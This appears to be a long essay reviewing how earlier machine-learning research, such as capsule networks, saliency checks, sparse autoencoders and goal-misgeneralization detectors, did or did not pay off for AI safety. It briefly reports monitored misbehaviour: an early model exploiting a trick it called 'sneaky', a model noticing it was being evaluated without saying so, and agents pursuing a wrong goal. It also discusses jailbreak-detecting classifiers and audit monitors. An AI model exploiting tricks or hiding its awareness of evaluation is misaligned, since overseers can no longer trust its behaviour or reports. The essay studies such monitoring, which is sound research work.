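Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed capsules to fix a weakness in ordinary image networks, which detect features such as eyes and mouths but keep little information about how they are arranged. *NASCaps* (2020) explains the design that Google researchers published in 2017. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that outputs a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that an object is present, and its numbers describe properties of the object such as position and rotation. Capsules for parts of an object predict what the whole looks like, and a procedure called routing strengthens the connections where the predictions agree.

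Capsule networks were meant to improve image recognition, but many people also hoped for safety benefits. Attackers can fool an ordinary network by changing an image so slightly that people don't notice. A network that checked whether the parts of an object fitted together might be harder to fool. In 2020 Yao Qin, Hinton and colleagues proposed a way to detect such attacks. The network reconstructs the image from the capsule for the object it has identified, and flags the input if the two don't match. Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique (2018) wrote in *CapsAcc* that capsule networks "have overtaken" traditional ones.

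They never came into wide use, and Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, offers a possible reason other than lack of merit. She argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but the computers of the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Deep learning succeeded after people began using graphics chips, which were originally made for video games and animation. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

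Capsule networks may have been unlucky in the same way. Hooker cites Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found in 2019 that the unusual operations in a capsule network run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed for matrix multiplication. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) adds that faster routing would not be enough, because the voting is slow too. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so few companies will do it for an idea with no customers.

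Marchisio and colleagues designed a chip for capsule networks in 2018, within a year of Google's network. *DESCNet* (2020) followed with a memory system, and *RoHNAS* (2022) searched automatically for capsule designs that were both efficient and hard to fool. But the 2018 chip was for running capsule networks that were already trained, and Barham and Isard's complaint was about training them. Hardware for training, which capsule researchers needed most, apparently never arrived.

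Hardware limits explain capsule networks' lack of commercial success better than they explain the unmet hopes for safety. Researchers can test robustness on small images, where slow training is manageable. Jindong Gu, Volker Tresp and Han Hu did so in their 2021 paper *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*. They tested distorted images and overlapping digits, among other things, and found that the routing could reduce robustness. An ordinary convolutional network with a few of the other capsule components outperformed the full capsule network. Better chips would not have changed these results, though the researchers did not test deliberate attacks, and large capsule networks might behave differently.

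Hooker's main example also has survivorship bias, since deep learning is famous because it eventually succeeded. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have worked on different hardware. Researchers can partly test this by training a capsule network and an ordinary one on the same amount of data for the same number of steps, even though the capsule network takes much longer. If the capsule network is still no more robust, slow hardware is not the reason.

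### Scoring the four cases

The scores are for the early undirected work in each case, so RLHF itself appears only as a descendant.

| Rule | Early preference learning | Influence functions | Word-vector directions | Capsule networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-use rule | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Descendant rule | Success, through RLHF | Success, if research on models counts as safety practice | Success, if probes and steering descend from it | Failure so far |
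| Guidance rule | Success | Success | Same doubt about descent | Failure so far: no known decision changed |
| Net-effect rule | Disputed | Unclear, probably small | Unclear, since word vectors also improved language software | Failure: no known benefit |

None of the four succeeds under the direct-use rule, but up to three succeed under the descendant rule, depending on what counts as a descendant. A later method should count as a descendant of an earlier one only if the later researchers reused something specific, such as mathematics, code or data rather than just a name, and would have struggled without it.

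On the first question, preference learning clearly drew on earlier work. Christiano and colleagues write that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group and collected feedback much as Wilson's group had. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, also describes their method as an extension of earlier ones. The second question, whether they needed that work, is harder to answer. The formula for comparisons had been in statistics for over 60 years, and Christiano had been writing about the general strategy since 2015, so he might well have developed the method without the robotics work, perhaps a little later. But his team could not have done it without deep reinforcement learning. They used two existing general-purpose training algorithms, with settings that other people had already found to work. RLHF may therefore owe more to undirected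 research on performance than to the early work on human feedback.

Influence functions have the strongest claim, because every later version uses the same formula. A good mathematician could have derived the formula again, but experimental evidence suggests that the inherited part matters. Of the methods Sindlinger and colleagues tested, one that leaves out the matrix *H* and just compares gradients consistently did worst. When possible, removing the inherited part of a method and measuring how much worse it performs seems a good way to answer the second question. Grosse and colleagues also depended on research into training neural networks more quickly, which gave them their fast approximation of *H*. A history of influence functions could easily leave that research out.

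The case for the word vectors is weak. Statisticians were fitting the kind of classifier used in probes decades before 2013, and adding vectors is elementary. Mikolov and his colleagues mainly gave later researchers a reason to expect meaningful directions, and nobody has identified a decision that depended on that expectation. By this test, the 2013 finding fails under both the descendant rule and the guidance rule. Influence functions can't be credited for probes either. Kowal and colleagues found that one approximates a version of the other, but only years after people had started using probes.

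No safety practice descends from capsule networks. A later safe system that shared only the name "capsule" with the 2017 design should not count as a descendant.

The test is not enough for backpropagation, which passes both questions for every method that uses a neural network. Without backpropagation there would also be no deep networks to make safe, so it should be judged by the net-effect rule, which counts its harms too.

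### What four chosen cases cannot show

Three successes out of four is a hit rate of 75%, which falls to 50% under the test for descent. Neither figure is a usable estimate, because the four ideas were chosen by outcome, three that came back and one that has not. Even with three successes in a random sample of four, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 95%.

The cases show that early verdicts can be wrong. Someone who gave up on human feedback in 2016 or on influence functions in 2020 would have missed what came next. But the cases can't show how often early verdicts are wrong, because ideas that researchers doubted and then rightly forgot have no later history to report.

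To estimate how often ideas come back, one would need a list of ideas that researchers had written off by a certain date. One could list every method that a paper published in 2020 called fragile, impractical or no better than a simpler alternative, then check which of them are used in safety practice in 2030. The list would include influence functions, along with many methods that hardly anyone remembers.

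## Controlled re-tests and the worth of a negative result

Saying that a method is no better than a simpler alternative means little unless somebody has run both under the same conditions. In a controlled re-test, researchers run published methods alongside a simpler method that might do the same job, or alongside a randomised control, such as an untrained network. If the control scores as well as the published method, the score is not evidence that the method works.

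### Pictures that look right

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's decision. If a network has correctly labelled a photograph of a bird, the map should ideally highlight the bird. Engineers wanted these maps to debug models and find hidden biases, and they often judged a new method by how sensible its maps looked.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods against two controls. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. In the other they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

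Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, passed. Integrated Gradients maps could mislead a viewer. The bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had become random, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the original map.

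Failing the sanity check nearly rules out a saliency method for debugging, because a map that does not depend on the network cannot help anyone find a fault in it. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is useful, since a map can change with the network and still mislead. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results also depend partly on how one draws the random numbers. The test still became popular, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, routinely applies it to its own new method.

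### Separating the factors behind the data

Pictures of a toy car may differ in the car's colour, its size and the camera angle. A disentangled representation would give each of these factors its own number, and researchers hoped that a network could learn such a representation without labels. The numbers would be easy to interpret, and other programs trained on them might need fewer examples.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) began by proving that a model cannot learn to separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data without extra assumptions about the data and the model. For example, suppose that the colour *c* and size *s* of an object in a set of pictures vary independently, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (*c* + *s*)/√2 and (*c* − *s*)/√2 are also independent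 and follow that same curve. A model built on these mixtures can generate exactly the same pictures, so no one could tell from the pictures alone which pair is the real one.

Real data might still have enough structure to help, so they also trained 12,600 networks, using six methods at six strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random starting points for each combination. They then scored how well each network had separated the known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, so a lucky run with bad settings could beat an unlucky run with good ones. Picking out the lucky runs required labels, which the methods were supposed to make unnecessary. Settings that worked on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another in only 59.3% of trials, and in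 54.9% if the measure of success changed too.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably let other programs learn from fewer examples either. Locatello and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the networks had mostly failed to separate the factors. They had not tested whether the numbers the networks produced were easier for people to interpret or helped to make decisions fairer. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) lists Locatello's later work on possible benefits, including fairness and abstract reasoning.

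### Alarms that lose to random asking

An agent can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing if the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same behavior during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent should collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall.

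Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, seem a natural way to detect this. Most research on them has dealt with ordinary tasks such as image classification. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave the CoinRun agent a helper with the right goal and used various detectors to determine when to call it. Five of them measured the agent's uncertainty about its next move. Two used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, applied to either the screen or the agent's internal activity.

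Agents that used any of the detectors to decide when to ask for help did better than an agent with no help. But an agent that asked just as often at random times did clearly better than those using any of the five uncertainty measures, and about as well as those using the anomaly detectors. The agents using uncertainty measures mostly asked after they had reached the wall and found no coin there.

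To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two ideal callers on the test levels themselves, which no real system could do. The first used the screen image as input, and called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second used only the agent's internal activity, and called for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It had learned to call for help near ledges. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin. If so, no detector that relies on the agent's activity could detect that the coin had moved.

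Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up in which the helper, once called, keeps control until the level ends. Deep SVDD and another sophisticated detector again failed to beat a random control, which this time decided at the start of each level whether to ask for help. The two best methods were simple. One asks for help when even the agent's most likely action has a low probability, and it had lost to the random control in 2024. The other asks at every step with a fixed probability, which was the random control in 2024. The ranking of the simple methods therefore depends on the rules for handing over control, but no sophisticated detector beat random asking in either study.

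Plaut points out that asking at every step works only because running to the wall does no harm. An agent with a dangerous wrong goal might cause harm before it asked. More varied training may be a better remedy where designers know what to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it wherever it was in the level.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

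Sparse autoencoders have been through more of these re-tests, and people had higher hopes for them. The idea comes from vision science. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to rebuild small patches of nature photographs from a few active elements at a time. The elements came to resemble edges at particular places and angles, much like the patterns that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field were trying to explain those cells and were not working on AI safety. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) still cites their paper alongside work on language models.

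An autoencoder is a network that turns an input *x* into a code *z* and then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. In a sparse autoencoder the code is long, but nearly all its entries are zero for any one input. A common version computes

*z* = max(0, *Ax* + *a*) and *x̂* = *Dz* + *d*,

and training adjusts *A*, *a*, *D* and *d* to make ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁ as small as possible. The first term is the error in the rebuilt input *x̂*. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and a larger *λ* pushes harder. Another version, TopK, keeps only the *K* largest entries. Each column of *D* is a direction, so the autoencoder describes every input as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People call the entries features.

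For a language model, *x* is the model's internal activity at one word or part of a word. Single neurons in these models tend to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse code might separate these features. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask another language model what they have in common.

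Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the history from there. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on images in 2011 and 2014 and found edges again. In 2023 two groups applied them to small language models and found features for things like Arabic text and scientific citations. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a commercial model and amplified it, producing a chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge. Many people hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts that an inspector could search for deception.

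### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply). They expected a classifier built on a few meaningful features to perform better on the new prompts than a linear probe, which uses all of the model's activity at once.

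Classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did worse on the new prompts than the linear probe, which scored above 0.999. This score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single feature scored lower, and classifiers that used several features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data helped, but not enough to match the linear probe. Part of the gap came from information the autoencoder lost, since a linear probe scored about 0.04 lower when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations.

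The features were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues. Doing so presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the features' value.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players, so its findings are less likely to be a fluke than a result from one task. It compared two hypothetical practitioners who choose a method for each task by trying the options on spare data. The first has five standard methods, and the second has those five plus sparse autoencoder probes. In ordinary conditions, the second practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the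 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. The extra option made no meaningful difference when there were very few examples or when the classes were very unequal in size. When some labels were wrong, the autoencoder probe showed no advantage in a direct comparison with a standard probe.

When the test data differed from the training data, the autoencoder probes often did worse. One feature scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English text but only 0.64 in French text.

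Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that read a whole text instead of only its last word. With that change, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard probes were still reading only the last word. When they could read the whole text too, the autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

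A third comparison, AxBench, covered 500 concepts. According to Peng and colleagues, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using the autoencoder to detect it, and telling a model in the prompt to talk about a concept worked better than using the autoencoder to make it do so. AxBench is still disputed, and *Methodological disaster zone* cites a reply that, going by its title, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

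### Sparse autoencoders against random ones

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers cannot check the features they find against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead made artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. Those three designs still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which people would normally read as reasonable success.

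The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. In that easier setting, BatchTopK, a similar design, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The result depends heavily on the design, so a reader who knows only the 9% figure would wrongly conclude that sparse autoencoders cannot find features.

The second experiment used real language models and compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with controls in which part of the autoencoder was fixed at random values. The controls nearly matched the ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a description predicts what activates a feature, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact without disturbing others.

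The control that did best overall was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with one at right angles to its starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Controls with fully frozen parts did worse on some measures. They explained about 0.6 of the variation in the model's activity, against 0.85 for a trained autoencoder, and scored around 0.6 on editing facts. At detecting concepts, though, one fully frozen control matched the trained version at 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck.

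*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders got similar interpretability scores whether they were trained on a real language model or one with random weights. The later version, retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings".

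These experiments give more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how people evaluate the method, not a verdict on the method itself. On a different measure, a trained autoencoder can score well above random features. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a model of people's disease histories and measured how well simple rules could recover each feature. The autoencoder scored 0.699 and random features scored 0.220. A cruder method, thresholding the model's own activity, scored 0.751 but reconstructed that activity very poorly.

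### The defence, and what auditors do

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results for sparse autoencoders all come from one kind of task, in which the user already knows the concept and wants to detect, remove or amplify it. Many simpler tools can do that. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to ask about, such as what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it does addition.

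They drew this line after seeing the results, which is some reason for suspicion, but it predicts where future successes should appear. It also needs the same kind of control. Kantamneni and colleagues used features to discover that a grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and that in another dataset AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They then found that they could have made both discoveries with an ordinary probe, although with more effort.

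Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to DeepMind's test in a comment on its post. He thinks even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data, so the test is weak evidence of whether its features are good. In his view, a failure of that kind should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed tasks and on known faults in the features, and that it should not be so hard to find a good use for a really powerful method.

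Marks gives a different example of a promising use. A classifier trained to guess people's professions may rely on gender, and its developer may have no labelled data to separate the two. Marks's group removed the gender features by hand. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still expects that removing features by hand will be needed when there is no such shortcut.

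Model audits are the clearest case of interpretability being used in safety practice. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* credits Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with introducing interpretability audits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Researchers look for transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, identify the features active there, and use them to monitor other transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises an example from the report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which features for backdoors and malware became active as an early version of the model exploited a trick that it called "sneaky".

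Such cases show that auditors use the features, but they don't show how much worse the auditors would have done without them. To measure that, a second team would have to search the same model with other tools. Marks mentions one such exercise, an auditing game in which researchers looked for a model's hidden flaw, and says that a plain semantic search of the training data was a competitive alternative.

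The auditors also complain about the tool. A short transcript can activate thousands to millions of features, many of them about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's researchers tried first averaging the activity over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of the turn 77% of the time, but they were less useful for telling one turn from another (74% correct against 95%).

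By late 2026 sparse autoencoders are one tool among several, and few people seem to expect them to provide a complete list of a model's concepts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company learned a great deal from them, but it introduces a method that describes a model's activity in sentences instead. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, this method showed during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes detected it was being evaluated without saying so.

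Research on better sparse autoencoders also continues, and the re-tests have changed how people do it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the 113 tasks as a standard test. The new designs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older ones on SAEBench, the usual set of benchmarks, but beat them only marginally on the 113 tasks. Chanin audited SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that people should stop using two of its measures.

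The 1996 vision research therefore counts as a success under the descendant rule, if an audit counts as safety practice. Later researchers reused its specific aim of rebuilding an input from a few active elements. Most of the work on language models had a safety aim from the start, so its successes and failures belong in the record of safety-directed research.

### From one failed task to the next

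People tend to conclude too much from a re-test. A method that is useful for one task in five would fail all five tasks in a random sample about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so five failures are quite compatible with a useful method. The failures are stronger evidence if the testers chose tasks where the method should do well. Smith and colleagues chose unfamiliar jailbreaks for this reason, though they later became less confident that even an ideal autoencoder should beat other methods on them.

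A failure may also be specific to one version of a method. Smith and colleagues write that it is "extremely hard" to tell a fundamental fault from a fixable one, and the gap between TopK and BatchTopK shows how much a design change can matter. Locatello's theorem applies to every method that learns without labels or extra assumptions, so improving such a method cannot overcome it. The theorem no longer applies once researchers add some labels.

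Re-tests also don't show what fraction of all methods work, because people re-test popular ones. The methods in this section all had many users before anyone checked them, and most published methods never become popular enough to be re-tested.

### What a negative result is worth

Under the guidance rule, a negative result can be a payoff if it changed what safety researchers did. For the result to be worth having, its benefit must also exceed the resources spent obtaining it. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, and a small example shows how to calculate it.

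A safety team has a year of work to assign. Method A would be worth 100 units of safety if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the team gives it a 50% chance of working. Method B would reliably be worth 40 units. With no further information, the team chooses A because its expected value is 50 units.

Now suppose the team can re-test A first, which uses 3 units. The test passes 90% of methods that work and fails 80% of those that don't. Out of 100 such teams, A works for 50, and passes the test for 45 of them. It doesn't work for the other 50, and fails the test for 40 of them. After a pass, A looks better than before, so the team keeps it. After a fail, A works in only 5 of 45 cases and is worth about 11 units on average, so the team switches to B. The average result is (45 × 100 + 45 × 40)/100 = 63 units, which is 13 more than without the test, before subtracting the 3 units the test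 uses.

Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Situation | Without the test | With the test | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 63 | 13 |
| Method B is worth only 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The team starts out 90% sure of A | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| The test fails only 30% of duds | 50 | 53 | 3 |

In the second and third rows the gain is zero because A is still the better choice even after a failed test, so the result is informative but doesn't change what the team does. In the last row the test does change decisions, but it is so lenient that its benefit barely exceeds the resources it uses. The 63 units already account for wrong verdicts, including the 5 teams in 100 that drop a method that works. A team that gave up on influence functions after the 2020 tests might have made this mistake.

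The 13 units are the value of the re-test. They leave out the effort of developing the failed method, so whether that method deserves any credit is a separate question. When A fails the test, switching to B raises the expected result from 11 to 40, a gain of 29. If safety researchers had spent 35 units of effort getting A ready to test, they would end up 9 units worse off overall (35 + 3 − 29). If other people had built A for other reasons, safety researchers would have spent only the 3 units on the test and would end up 26 ahead (29 − 3). This favours undirected research, because other people do most of the work.

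But even 26 may be too high. If A had never existed, the team would have gone straight to B and collected its 40 units without needing a test. A failed method has saved safety researchers something only if they would otherwise have pursued the same idea and discovered the failure themselves. If the safety team in Mara's case had planned a monitor only because of her module, her result just put them back where they would have been without the module.

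### Whether any failure can now count as a success

People can always claim afterwards that a failure taught somebody something, so if lessons count, every failure could be called a payoff. The guidance rule guards against this by requiring a named decision. Also requiring a likely alternative and a cost makes the rule much stricter.

DeepMind's results meet the first demand. The team wrote down what it had been doing, what it would do less of and why, although it was acting on other groups' results as well as its own. The work also led the team to expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute. Nobody has measured whether the team's new projects achieved more than further work on sparse autoencoders would have.

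The saliency checks changed how researchers test explanations, and Korznikov's controls follow the same pattern seven or eight years later. To count this effect on research as a benefit to safety, a scorer would still need a case where someone dropped a misleading saliency map they would otherwise have relied on.

The disentanglement study does badly because there is no sign that it changed anybody's plans, even though it contained a warning that safety researchers could have used. In 2018, before the boom in sparse autoencoders began, it showed that learning without labels may produce different factors on every run, and that some outside guidance is needed. *ClasSAE* (2026) lists the known faults of sparse autoencoders, including dictionaries that change with the random starting point, and suggests that a lack of outside guidance is partly to blame.

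Most failures would never reach this test, because they produce no result at all. People learn very little about what works from a machine learning idea that was abandoned without a proper test, just as they learn little from medical promises that never reached a randomised trial. When a team does test an idea, it could remove most of the doubt by writing down beforehand what it will do if the method fails.

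## Expert scorecards and records of the field

Researchers sometimes write down which kinds of work they expect to make AI safer, years before anyone can check. These records are valuable even when the predictions turn out wrong, because the researchers can't quietly revise them afterwards.

### Critch's ten scores

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas out of 10 on how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary, and forecast that score for 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had hardly deferred to other researchers.

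| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
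| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is a system's ability to keep working in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it should make decisions. Computational social choice develops algorithms for group decisions. RLHF is a form of preference learning.

Critch gave robustness a 1 because he expected companies to use any progress mainly to deploy more AI sooner, which would also leave governments less time to agree on treaties. He expected companies to use preference learning mainly to design products and advertisements that people would like. He thought they had strong commercial reasons to do both kinds of research anyway, so he also scored both low on neglect.

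These two reasons partly conflict. If companies would soon have made the same progress themselves, an extra researcher adds little safety but also hardly speeds up deployment. That suggests an effect close to zero, which is consistent with a score of 1 but weakens the claim that such research does harm.

Critch's high scores depend on a theory of how technical research helps governments. A company can resist a proposed rule by saying nobody knows how to comply with it, but that objection is harder to make once researchers have published a method. Critch hoped interpretability would help outsiders hold developers responsible for their systems, and perhaps help rival countries trust each other enough to sign treaties. He also complained that a technology company could build a dangerous algorithm in private, while a drug company working with viruses had to follow safety rules and accept outside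 audits.

Critch expected public demands of this kind to grow over the next 10 to 30 years, and some came sooner. The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and California passed a transparency law for AI developers in 2025. It is less clear that technical research on accountability made these laws possible. One commenter on Critch's post, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators already make such companies document every step of development and can keep a product off the market. Governments could apply the same rules to AI without new techniques, so the commenter ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did.

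### Whether RLHF proved him wrong

Critch gave preference learning a 1, the lowest score in his table, two years before ChatGPT made RLHF famous. He said his scores took harmful uses into account, so they are closer to the net-effect rule than to the direct-use rule, and researchers still dispute RLHF's net effect. Under the direct-use rule, the 1 would look like a serious mistake, since few safety methods have been used more widely.

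He had also predicted RLHF's success. In a footnote, he recalled deciding in 2011 that deep learning would probably take off and make a great deal of alignment work necessary. He now worried that preference learning and alignment research would similarly take off in the 2020s and 2030s, before people had worked out how large numbers of AI systems and people could live together safely. RLHF's popularity therefore confirms this prediction but doesn't settle his other one, that RLHF would do little to prevent extinction.

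Christiano questioned Critch's account of how companies decide when to release a system. If a company waits until reliability reaches 90 points, research that adds 10 points makes the release earlier, but the public still gets a system with 90. Suppose instead that the company waits until reliability and speed add up to 150, and would have released a system with 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. With 10 more points of reliability, it can release at 90 and 60, so the public gets a slower but more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that he treats it as the only factor. Microsoft's 2023 release of its Bing chatbot, which gave alarming answers, is some evidence against a strict threshold, though Microsoft may not have known how badly the chatbot would behave.

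Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that preference learning and robustness should score well even if Critch was right about governance. He reasoned that the public would mostly demand that AI systems have some loosely described property, such as fairness. Developers could meet such a demand by working out which behaviour has the property, training the system on examples or comparisons of that behaviour, and using robustness research to make sure the system behaves the same way in new situations. Shah expected this to work within a decade for some demands, such as ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. This forecast is more useful than a score out of 10 because someone could test it in 2030.

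Shah also disagreed with Critch about which risks were largest. Critch seemed to trust commercial incentives to take care of preference learning and robustness, and worried more about governance. Shah was much more optimistic about governance. He had estimated a 10% chance that, even with those incentives, AI systems that do not try to do what people want would cause an existential catastrophe if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. People with these two views could agree about everything RLHF has done so far and still score it differently.

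Critch's ten scores are also less independent than they look. He listed the areas in order of social complexity, from a single AI system with no people to many systems and many people, and the helpfulness scores tend to rise in that order, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. Most of the scores follow from one belief, that the most serious dangers come from the interaction of many people and AI systems, so if that belief is wrong, most of the scores are wrong too.

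Critch has kept to this position. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argues that whether any technical field, including alignment, helps humanity depends on how people apply it. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, from the same year, he expects human extinction to come from "industrial dehumanization" after machines become as capable as people, because an increasingly powerful share of humanity will accept it. He works in health technology to preserve an industry that has a commercial interest in keeping people alive. Neither post reports a result that would show whether the 2020 scores were right.

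### What survives a change of paradigm

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote in 2022 that machine learning goes through "tsunamis", in which a new approach makes most earlier techniques useless. Language researchers, for example, abandoned nearly everything that came before BERT, a Google model from 2018, and image researchers did the same after AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

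Hendrycks and Woodside argued that someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a method still used in 2022, but could have built a lasting dataset or recruited students who later became professors. In their view, datasets, research communities and a culture of safety survive a change of paradigm even when techniques do not. Zachary's friendship data, which network scientists took up decades later, fits this pattern. If they are right, counting only surviving techniques misses much of the benefit of research.

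Their examples have important exceptions, though. BERT is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and AlexNet was a much larger version of a kind of network from the 1980s. Researchers built each new paradigm partly from older ideas, some of which had been out of fashion. Most techniques may well disappear, but the few that survive can matter a great deal, and a count of the survivors wouldn't show this.

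Hendrycks and Woodside also thought large models were likely to transform reinforcement learning next, as they had already transformed work on language and images. Reinforcement learning still needed careful tuning to produce reasonable results. They considered deep learning a less risky choice for safety researchers, because safety methods designed for reinforcement learning might become obsolete.

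Reinforcement learning is now central to how companies train their leading models. They use it to shape a model's behaviour and to teach it to reason, by rewarding correct answers to maths and programming problems that a computer can check. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model trained this way, o1, in 2024. Anyone who took the forecast to mean that reinforcement learning would become unimportant would have been badly wrong.

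Hendrycks and Woodside made a narrower prediction that was partly right. Researchers used to train many agents from scratch in small simulated worlds, but now they more often start with a language model already trained on text. Safety methods for the small worlds, such as the impact measures Turner worked on, seem to have been used little in language models.

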